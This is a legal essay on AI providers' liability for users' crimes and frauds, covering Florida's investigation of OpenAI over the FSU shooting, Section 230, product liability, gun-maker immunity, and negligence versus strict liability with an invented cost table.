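Florida is trying to apply the criminal law of aiding and abetting to a chatbot's answers. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, and found that he had used ChatGPT before the shooting. *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would encounter more people on campus. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Ikner also asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

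Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. His office argued in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be a principal to it, as responsible as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face a murder charge.

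The office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. It also demanded organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting, along with the company's public statements about the attack. These records could show what OpenAI's managers expected to go wrong and who was in charge. The published list does not include records of whether anyone at the company saw Ikner's conversations.

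OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told NPR in a written statement that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She described it as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

The investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), and by early December there were no reports of charges against OpenAI. Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that Ikner's own trial will not start until June 2027. Florida has also filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In late September it asked,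 as part of that suit, for a temporary halt to OpenAI's development of new models, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). The civil case does not decide whether OpenAI committed a crime.

If a jury convicts Ikner, there will be a principal, and prosecutors could plausibly argue that ChatGPT's answers assisted him. That argument would not fail because he could have found the same information elsewhere, though this does make the help less important. OpenAI was also running the service that produced the answers, so it would have difficulty describing itself as a bystander. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a comparable excuse from Air Canada, which tried to treat its website's chatbot as a separate entity after the chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. However, that was a civil claim for careless misstatement, so the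 customer did not need to prove that the airline intended anything criminal.

Florida's theory is weakest on intent. Attorney General Uthmeier's summary of the law leaves it out, but the state's standard jury instruction on principals requires that the defendant consciously intended the crime to be done. He told reporters that he would look at who "knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and acknowledged that he was uncertain whether OpenAI was criminally liable. What someone should have done is a question of negligence, not intent. If OpenAI's executives knew that some users might seek help with violence, they had roughly the knowledge that gun manufacturers had in *Smith & Wesson*.

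### Whose knowledge counts

A human adviser who answered Ikner's series of questions might well have realised what he was planning, which makes Uthmeier's comparison with a person persuasive. But the comparison assumes that someone did realise it, and prosecutors have yet to identify such a person. OpenAI told WPTV that it identified an account it believed was Ikner's after learning of the shooting (*Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). If no employee read the conversations before then, nobody at the company knew about him.

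US criminal law normally attributes guilt to a company through its people. In a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates, the Supreme Court held that a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts have gone further, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew about a customer's suspicious withdrawals. Other courts have been wary of this method. It also combines only what human beings knew, so if no employee knew anything about Ikner, it would not show that the company did.

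A prosecutor might instead argue that the model's processing should count as the company's knowledge. OpenAI says that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent", so it can seem odd for the company to disclaim what the system detected. This argument is somewhat persuasive, particularly if an automated classifier had marked the conversation as dangerous. But a high risk score is not a belief that a particular man will commit murder, much less a wish that he succeed. The argument would also discourage providers from improving their detectors, because a provider with a better detector would be treated as having more incriminating knowledge than a provider with no detector.

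Prosecutors could make a more conventional argument based on wilful blindness. They would need to show that someone at OpenAI thought it highly probable that a particular user was planning violence and deliberately avoided finding out. A manager who told staff to leave the most alarming alerts unopened, so that the company could later deny knowing about them, would come close to meeting that standard. Having too few reviewers for the number of alerts would look like negligence instead.

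The legal position is different when employees read the messages. Before a shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account, and Michigan Public cites reporting that staff considered telling the police. Those employees had the kind of knowledge that appears to be missing in the Florida case. But OpenAI had banned the account, which is hard to reconcile with a purpose of helping its owner.

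In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes, which suggests that existing law may not reach far enough. The penalties would apply to companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training or safety settings, as CBS News reported in *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. His office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. If a statute required neither, OpenAI could be guilty on the same facts that make the current aiding-and-abetting theory so doubtful.

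### A lower threshold in German law

The mental threshold for aiding and abetting differs in other countries. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who is liable under German criminal law when a user generates realistic child sexual abuse images with an AI model. Prosecutors and legal scholars worked through hypothetical cases independently and then resolved their disagreements. They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that a person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting.

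German law makes only individuals criminally liable, so prosecutors don't have to attribute intent to a company. They would look at the company's legal representative, or at an independent developer or researcher who released the model. Conditional intent is enough, meaning that the person recognised that the crime might happen and accepted the risk. This is easier to prove than American-style purpose.

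Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that aiding and abetting is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation has reduced the risk to a tolerable level, while weak or absent moderation may be evidence that the accused person accepted the risk. Safeguards for a downloadable model have to be in place when the user downloads it, while for a hosted model the question of whether they are in place arises again with every request. If another developer modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last.

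A ban in the terms of use gives no protection and may even help the prosecution, because it can show that the defendant foresaw the crime. In *Cox*, by contrast, the majority treated the company's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged piracy. The approaches are partly compatible, because a provider that enforces its ban has a better defense in either country than one that only writes it down.

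The German analysis interprets statutes rather than reporting a conviction, and it concerns an offence that German law treats with unusual severity. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has generally been more protective of everyday business conduct. Under its rule, a professional who merely thinks that a client might misuse a service usually isn't guilty of aiding, unless the client was clearly inclined to commit the crime. A provider of a general-purpose model would rely on that rule.

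### The debt collector, before and after a complaint

In the debt-collection example, the start-up commits the fraud and the provider's model helps by writing the demands, so there is both a wrongdoer and an act of help. Before anyone complains, the provider's staff know only that some customers are dishonest. That knowledge is not enough for criminal aiding and abetting. It is also not enough under *Halberstam*, because nobody at the provider is aware of having a role in this fraud or any other.

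Then a debtor writes to the provider with proof that her debt never existed, and an employee reads the letter. The provider now knows that one demand was false. It doesn't yet know that the start-up is committing fraud, because honest firms also make bookkeeping errors. But suppose the employee finds thirty similar complaints and asks the start-up about them, and the start-up admits that its founders have been adding invented debts. If the provider keeps the account open after that, its staff know that the start-up is committing fraud and that the next batch of emails will probably contain more false demands.

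The provider would still be difficult to convict of a crime. FedEx allegedly kept serving pharmacies after their owners were arrested, and that prosecution failed. Like FedEx, the provider would be supplying its usual service at its usual price. But *Rosemond* left open whether a seller is guilty of aiding and abetting if it knows about a buyer's crime but doesn't care, and a sensible lawyer would advise against testing that question in court. In Germany, a manager who expected more fraudulent demands and accepted that outcome would face a greater risk of conviction.

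A civil suit would have a better chance. The provider would be generally aware of its role in the fraud, and its help would be substantial under *Halberstam*'s factors because the model writes every demand, perhaps for months. The link between the help and the fraud is also much closer than in *Taamneh*, because the model's text itself deceives the debtor. The provider's best defence would be that it gave the start-up no special treatment. If the court extended the majority's rule in *Cox* to fraud, that defence would probably succeed, since the provider neither encouraged the fraud nor designed its service for it. Under Sotomayor's approach, the debtor could argue that the provider kept serving the start-up while substantially certain of the result.

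The provider's later actions could make its legal position much worse. If an account manager helped the founders reword the emails so that debtors would stop checking their records, that would resemble what Backpage's employees did for advertisers. If a manager suspected the truth and told staff to stop opening complaints about a profitable customer, a court could treat that as knowledge.

Legislators can also choose a lower threshold for a particular trade. The US Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids giving substantial assistance to a telemarketer when the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the telemarketer is breaking certain provisions of the rule. The helper need not want the fraud to succeed. The rule covers telephone sales, so it would not apply to the start-up's emails. But under a similar rule for AI services, a provider that kept the account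 open after the founders' admission would have very little defense.

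## The argument that providers are neutral platforms

Legislatures can also move the threshold in a supplier's favour, by blocking claims that ordinary law would allow. The US Congress has done this for websites and for gun makers, and some politicians and AI companies have wanted something similar for AI models. Their case for treating model providers as neutral platforms has five premises:

1. A model is a general-purpose tool, and the provider offers it to everyone on the same terms.
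2. The user is the one who chooses to do wrong.
3. The provider cannot know what each user is doing.
4. Policing users closely enough to find out would cost honest people their privacy, block lawful uses, and hurt small providers more than large ones.
5. A supplier in this position should answer only for wrongs of its own, such as lying about its product.

If all five are true, the debt-collection start-up should answer for its fraud and the provider should not.

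### How far the premises hold

Models are general-purpose, and courts give that some weight. It helped the companies in both *Taamneh* and *Cox* that they had served wrongdoers no differently from anyone else. But a model provider picks its customers and trains its model to refuse certain requests, which makes it less neutral than a telephone company, the usual comparison, which must generally connect any lawful call. Defenders of neutrality can reply that if refusals counted against a provider, it would have a reason to refuse nothing. A similar problem arose in 1995, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly libellous post, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which protects online services even if they moderate.

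That is a good reply about refusals, but it doesn't make the model's answers neutral. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing about AI advertising tools, argue that such a tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser has an unlawful purpose. A locksmith who tells anyone who asks how to open a particular back door also treats everyone alike, but he still supplies the instructions.

Users also choose the wrongs they commit. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued a user whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with its model Grok. xAI argues that its terms of service oblige him to pay for the lawsuits that victims have brought against the company. Anyone who makes such material is certainly the main wrongdoer. But in a separate suit against xAI, a plaintiff alleges that her stepfather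 chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If so, the company's decisions about what Grok would refuse affected which tool he used, and perhaps how much harm he did. As with Gardner's hitman, the wrongdoer's free choice doesn't excuse whoever helped him. Many offenders also couldn't pay full compensation, so if the provider is immune, their victims may have nobody else worth suing.

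The argument that providers don't know what their users intend is strongest when nothing in a request reveals it. OpenAI makes this argument in a civil suit over the Florida State University shooting, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Other requests describe the wrongdoing, and a provider that hosts its model receives them even if no employee reads them.

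A federal judge in California gave little weight to that last distinction in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it relied heavily on automated systems to review ads. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes Chief Judge Richard Seeborg's reply that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not now claim "it had no idea what was going on". He thought a jury could infer actual knowledge because the ads were so obviously fraudulent. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, objects that the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. The objection is fair, and Florida's prosecutors would face the same question. But the question matters less once a person has been told, as happens when the start-up's founders confess.

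The argument is strongest on the drawbacks of policing. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and divorces, and a provider that had to investigate every suspicious phrase would need staff to read many of these conversations. Harmful requests can also be hard to recognize, because a security engineer testing her own company's network asks much the same questions as a hacker. Large providers can pay for reviewers and lawyers, but a small one might have to leave the market. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, raises a similar worry about litigation. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that a company that loses an early ruling on Section 230 immunity cannot appeal it immediately, so services of every size may face long and expensive cases even if they would eventually win.

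The burden of policing depends on what the law requires, though. Reading everyone's conversations is a heavy burden, but closing one account after thirty well-documented complaints is not. The neutralist can answer that even a duty to act on complaints would do damage, because a frightened provider would drop customers without investigating, including honest debt collectors, who also attract plenty of complaints. That risk is a reason to require good evidence before any duty to act arises, and a strong reason not to require general monitoring, but it doesn't justify protecting a provider that already has the evidence.

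### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main US precedent for treating online companies as neutral. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property or certain claims about sex trafficking. But it can block state prosecutions, so it could matter in Florida if it covered ChatGPT's answers.

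Whether Section 230 covers AI model providers depends largely on the word "another" in the phrase "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a website that helps write a libel is itself a content provider. Courts usually ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

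A language model composes new text, so its provider's immunity is doubtful. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that a basic model is unlikely to qualify in many cases, but that the answer depends on the system's design. A system that only quotes existing pages resembles a search engine, whose snippets courts have protected. One that retrieves pages and paraphrases them is harder to classify, since it may add a falsehood that none of the pages contained. If a model mostly repeats what the user typed, the company looks more like a host.

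Henderson and colleagues also point out that a company can make its model safer by hiring people to write examples of good answers, but this makes the output look more like the company's own speech. Relying on user ratings instead would strengthen the company's claim to immunity but make the model easier to manipulate. A court that took this reasoning far enough would reward providers for doing less safety work, which was the problem with the Prodigy decision.

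Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question of whether Section 230 protects AI output in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, and that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. Commentators often cite the remark, but he made it while questioning a lawyer and went on to say "let's assume that's right". The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Later that year, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly exclude generative AI from the law's protection, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

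Lower courts have begun to distinguish between amplifying other people's content and helping to create it. Seeborg decided *Bouck* and a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day in March 2026. Both arose from schemes that used advertisements to sell nearly worthless Chinese shares. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, and he dismissed their case because the scammers alone had created the false content. The *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tool had produced some of the ads' text and images, and he held that Section 230 did not protect Meta against that allegation.

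Seeborg cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10 per cent a week. The tool added lines including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg accepted that it would never have produced them without a scammer's prompt, but still attributed the language to Meta. The ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In June he dismissed *Bouck* after all, because a federal securities statute barred the state-law claims.

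One district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) found that by February no court had expressly extended Section 230 to a model's output. Her firm represents the activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over false accusations generated by its former chatbot, Bard. In July a Delaware judge let that case proceed on ordinary defamation principles, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Techdirt reports that in Germany, which has no Section 230, a Munich court has treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own content. Those cases concern falsehoods that a model made up, whereas in cases of misuse the user commits at least part of the wrong.

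That division would matter to the debt collector's victims. The start-up supplied the false balance of $400, so the provider could argue that the lie came from another content provider and that its model had only put it into a letter. If the model added a threat of arrest that nobody had asked for, the threat would be its own contribution. For this reason, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to keep hosting separate from generating, but a company whose main product is generated text can't easily do that.

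### What *Garcia* decided about products and speech

Providers have also defended a model's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and she sued the company behind it. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims.

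Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as the Daily Journal reported. She left that question open and allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment interest in receiving speech. On product liability, she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas or expression in the conversations.

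The court decided only that Garcia could try to prove a defect. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Some later accounts give the decision too much weight. Tran (2026), for example, writes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the court resolved the case cleanly as one of defective design.

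*Garcia* bears on neutrality because a company that sells a product can owe duties about the product's design whether or not it is also a publisher. The case did not involve misuse, since the user was the person harmed. A lawsuit over a customer's crime would be harder to win, because the provider could blame the customer.

### Attempts to write neutrality into law

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to settle part of the question by statute. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends barring states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It would also stop states from regulating AI development, but they would keep their "laws of general applicability", including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers.

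These recommendations are hard to reconcile. Negligence law applies to everyone, yet a negligence suit over the start-up's fraud would make the provider pay for a third party's unlawful conduct. It is also unclear whether "penalize" covers compensation or only fines and criminal sentences. Tran expects such a clause to push states towards narrow design rules, like California's requirement that companion chatbots have procedures for users in crisis. If a state required providers to keep monitoring users and adjusting their safeguards, a provider could more easily argue that the state was punishing it for what users did.

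The framework has no legal force of its own (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later proposals in Congress adopted its idea of overriding state law but added duties for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. The draft would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft would regulate developers more heavily, combining an override of state AI laws with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December 2026 Congress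 had not enacted the White House's clause on third-party conduct.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines frontier models as those that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. This includes harm from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that somebody used the model to create. To qualify, a developer must have published its safety protocol and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

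A developer that was merely careless would therefore keep its protection. The threshold would also, oddly, let victims sue for negligence over an attack that injured ninety people but not over one that injured a hundred. There is a case for limiting liability for disasters, because no company can insure against unlimited losses. US law caps liability for nuclear accidents, for example, but it also makes reactor operators carry insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims. The Illinois conditions are about publishing documents, which does not compensate victims. OpenAI supported SB 3444 but later withdrew its support. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should not release a company from accountability. Another Illinois bill, SB 315, focuses on developers' safety duties.

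### The comparison with gun makers

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, the statute that Mexico tried to get around in *Smith & Wesson*, already gives one industry much of what the White House clause would give AI developers. It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm from other people's criminal misuse, in federal as well as state courts. It does not bar criminal prosecution, and it has six exceptions:

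- Victims can sue someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.
- They can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to a person who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. They can also sue a seller whose negligence consists of breaking a safety law.
- They can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation caused the harm.
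- Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- Injured people can sue over defects in design or manufacture, but not if the gun fired because of someone's deliberate criminal act.
- The US attorney general can bring actions to enforce federal gun laws.

Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the exception for unlawful marketing to sue Remington, which made the rifle. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let them proceed with their claim that Remington's advertising broke the state's unfair trade practices law, and in 2022 the families settled for $73 million.

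Under the entrustment exception, a gun dealer who hears a customer announce an attack loses the statute's protection. This resembles the moral judgment about the shopkeeper who hears her customer announce a stabbing. The White House clause has no such exception, unless a court finds one in the states' power to enforce general laws. SB 3444 would protect a developer that should have known what a particular customer was planning, unless its failure was reckless. Both proposals could therefore protect AI developers more on this point than Congress has protected gun dealers.

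Congress also protected a trade that it already regulated. Gun dealers need a federal licence, must keep records and must run background checks on buyers. Someone who thinks lawsuits are a poor way to control guns can point to those rules as the alternative. The White House framework offers much less of an alternative, since it advises Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

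### Where in the supply chain the argument fits

The neutrality argument suits a chip maker best. A company that sells processors writes none of the model's answers and ordinarily sees none of the requests. Section 230 doesn't help it, because it isn't being sued over published information, but aiding-and-abetting law already gives such a remote seller considerable protection. Even so, governments restrict who may buy the most advanced chips, so a chip maker can't ignore who its customers are.

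The argument is weaker, but still respectable, for a company that hosts other companies' models. Henderson and colleagues think such a host, like HuggingFace Chat when it offered only third parties' models, probably has Section 230 immunity even if the model's creator does not, because the text comes from somebody else. But a cloud host may be able to review prompts and suspend customers, so it can't always say it had no way of knowing how they used the model. Its claim to neutrality is also weaker if it helps to build the model. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let claims proceed against Google, which the plaintiff accused of contributing to Character.AI's technology.

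A developer that releases open weights can claim not to know who uses its model, but it can't claim to be neutral about the design, because it decided what the model would be able to do and whether to release it. Section 230 may not protect the developer either. Henderson and colleagues doubt that the statute, which protects online services, covers a model running offline on someone's own device.

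The neutrality argument is weakest for a developer that hosts its own model and answers the user directly, because that developer trained the model, receives the request, produces the text and can decline. It can still reasonably say that it didn't know the $400 debt was false and shouldn't have to check every customer's ledger. But neither point justifies writing another letter after the founders have admitted the fraud.

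## Negligence, product liability and who can prevent misuse most cheaply

Nobody at the provider knows that the debt-collection start-up's demands are false until its founders confess. A debtor who wants compensation from the provider for demands sent before then has to argue that it should have discovered the fraud or made it harder to commit. This is a claim in negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Negligence does not require a guilty state of mind, so a careless provider can be liable for it even when it is not liable for aiding and abetting.

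### What a victim has to prove

The debtor must show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A provider could dispute all four.

Courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers had no general duty to shooting victims to market handguns more carefully. It worried about the huge number of possible plaintiffs and the many links between a manufacturer and a gunman. But it suggested that a manufacturer might owe a duty if it had reason to know that a particular distributor was regularly supplying traffickers. A model provider also has a vast number of customers. But if it hosts the model, there are fewer links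 between it and the victim, who may receive text that the provider's own machines produced.

The provider will also argue that the founders' fraud broke the chain of causation. In US law, a crime usually doesn't break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a Washington landlord had removed its doorman and left entrances unguarded while robberies in the hallways increased. A federal appeals court held it liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder, because the doorman was there to keep intruders out. But a landlord has a much closer relationship with its tenants than a provider has with a stranger's debtors. LawAI, a research institute, warns that courts may treat deliberate misuse, or a wrongdoer's alterations to a model, as a separate cause that relieves the developer of liability.

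Even if the chain of causation is intact, the carelessness must have contributed to the harm. California courts ask whether it was a "substantial factor", according to Ayanian in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The debtor would have trouble showing this if the founders would have written equally convincing letters themselves.

Her biggest difficulty may be that her loss is purely financial. She lost $400 but suffered no injury or property damage, and negligence law seldom compensates strangers for that kind of loss. Product liability has the same limit in most of the United States. Fraud is therefore one of the harder kinds of misuse to sue a provider over, even though a provider can easily foresee it.

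### How much care is reasonable

Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Falcone*, gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's test, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

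To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, including 50 fraudsters who each do $200,000 of harm. A background check costs $40 per customer. It catches 60 per cent of fraudsters but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest customers, and each wrongful rejection costs the customer $3,000 in disrupted business. The provider can check everyone or only the 10,000 customers who look riskiest, a group that includes 40 of the fraudsters.

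| | Check everyone | Check the riskiest 10,000 | Extend the check to the other 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters caught | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Harm averted | $6.0m | $4.8m | $1.2m |
| Cost of running the checks | $4.0m | $0.4m | $3.6m |
| Loss to honest customers | $3.0m | $0.3m | $2.7m |
| Total cost | $7.0m | $0.7m | $6.3m |
| Honest customers rejected | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 900 |

Checking everyone costs more than it saves, so a provider isn't negligent under Hand's test for declining to do so. But it is negligent if it doesn't check the riskiest customers, because it could avert $4.8 million of harm for $0.7 million. If each fraudster did more than about $1.05 million of damage, it would be worth checking the other 90,000 customers as well.

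In both cases, most of the customers the provider rejects are honest: about 97 per cent if it checks everyone, and 81 per cent if it checks only the riskiest. Fraudsters make up only one customer in 2,000 overall and one in 250 of the risky group, so even a small error rate among honest customers produces more rejections than a good detection rate among fraudsters. Reviewing the 124 or so rejected customers in the risky group by hand before closing their accounts would cost about $62,000, at $500 each, and could save honest customers up to $300,000.

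The detection rate also affects the debtor's lawsuit. If the start-up was in the risky group, a check would have had a 60 per cent chance of catching it, which just meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the check caught only 40 per cent of fraudsters, skipping it would still be careless, but she would probably lose because she couldn't show that the check would have prevented the harm.

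A real provider would have to estimate all these numbers, and fraudsters would learn to look like low-risk customers. The calculation is still useful because a critic who uses it has to name a precaution and count the burden on honest people, and a provider who uses it can't treat the cost of checking everyone as a reason to check nobody.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Hand's test concerns one party's precautions, but several parties could often have prevented the same harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take worthwhile precautions and to accept the accidents that would cost too much to prevent.

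Wentworth (2023), in a forum post titled *Principles For Product Liability*, argues that the manufacturer can usually prevent misuse most cheaply. Any single user can easily behave well, but among millions of users some certainly won't, and only the designer can reduce the total amount of misuse. Wentworth adds that a business can keep operating under liability. A railway that has to pay for the crops its sparks set alight can go on running trains if they are worth more than the crops. He expects AI companies to pay for some misuse, add the cost to their prices, and block the worst offenders.

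A reply to Wentworth's post distinguishes carelessness from malice. A designer can often make a product safe for absent-minded users with a single change, so that none of them has to be constantly vigilant. A malicious user can avoid the harm simply by not causing it, while the designer has to defeat an opponent who adapts. This is a good objection to assuming that the designer can always prevent misuse cheaply.

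In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute argues for holding the customer responsible. He opposed a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for users' securities violations unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. He argues that a brokerage firm has a compliance department and knows how it is using the model, and that even an amateur investor can get legal advice about one planned transaction more cheaply than a provider can guard against every possible violation. He also fears that plaintiffs would sue the provider because it has more money, leaving it to pay for other people's wrongs.

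He is right about customers who want to obey the law. An honest start-up with bad records could correct its own ledger far more cheaply than the provider could. Dishonest founders could prevent their own fraud most cheaply by stopping, but they won't, so the useful comparison is between the parties that might act: the provider, the start-up's payment processor, and the debtors. The payment processor may well be best placed, because it would see an unusual number of refund requests. The provider would be better placed if the founders asked its model to invent the debts.

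In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out when the law should make one party responsible for stopping another's wrongs. He gave four conditions:

- Ordinary penalties don't deter enough of the wrongdoers.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them.
- The gatekeeper can stop them reliably, whatever they want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
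- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrongs at reasonable cost.

Penalties often fail to deter online fraudsters, who may be abroad or have no money. A provider has some reason to protect its reputation, but it also earns fees from customers it doesn't investigate. The cost of detection depends on how well the provider can identify risky customers. Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, because a fraudster whom one provider rejects can turn to another provider, an unauthorised reseller or an open-weight model. Kraakman's conditions therefore support gatekeeper duties most strongly where a wrongdoer needs something that only a few hosted models can do, and much less strongly for a task such as writing a threatening letter.

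### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the invented example, a careful provider checks the riskiest customers and catches 24 fraudsters, but the other 26 do $5.2 million of harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss unless they can recover it from the fraudsters. Under strict liability, the provider would bear it and could recover the money by charging each customer about $52 more.

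The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He would treat the development and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that already includes blasting with explosives. A plaintiff in a negligence case usually has to point to a specific precaution the company should have taken. That is difficult when nobody knows which precautions would make advanced models safe, and Weil thinks a company that has to pay whether or not it was negligent will work harder to find them. LawAI recommends strict liability for a narrower set of harms, those from attacks on critical infrastructure and from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

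Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a qualified defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks it suits foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, because it is flexible enough to cover their many uses. He also thinks it takes better account than strict liability of "externalized benefits", or benefits to people other than the provider. A model might help a researcher find a drug that benefits thousands of patients who never pay the provider. A strictly liable provider would pay for all the harm its model did but collect only part of the value, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm.

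The invented example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the check cost $10 instead of $40. A strictly liable provider would save $1.2 million in damages by spending $0.9 million to extend the check to the other 90,000 customers. But the check would wrongly reject some honest customers, who would lose $2.7 million, and the provider would ignore that loss except for any fees it lost. A negligence rule avoids this result because a court can count the honest customers' losses when it decides what care was reasonable.

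Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law by extending the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. This might help the debtor if the model invented a threat of arrest. He would also introduce a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, a plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the company did wrong. This would answer part of Weil's complaint that plaintiffs must identify the missing precaution.

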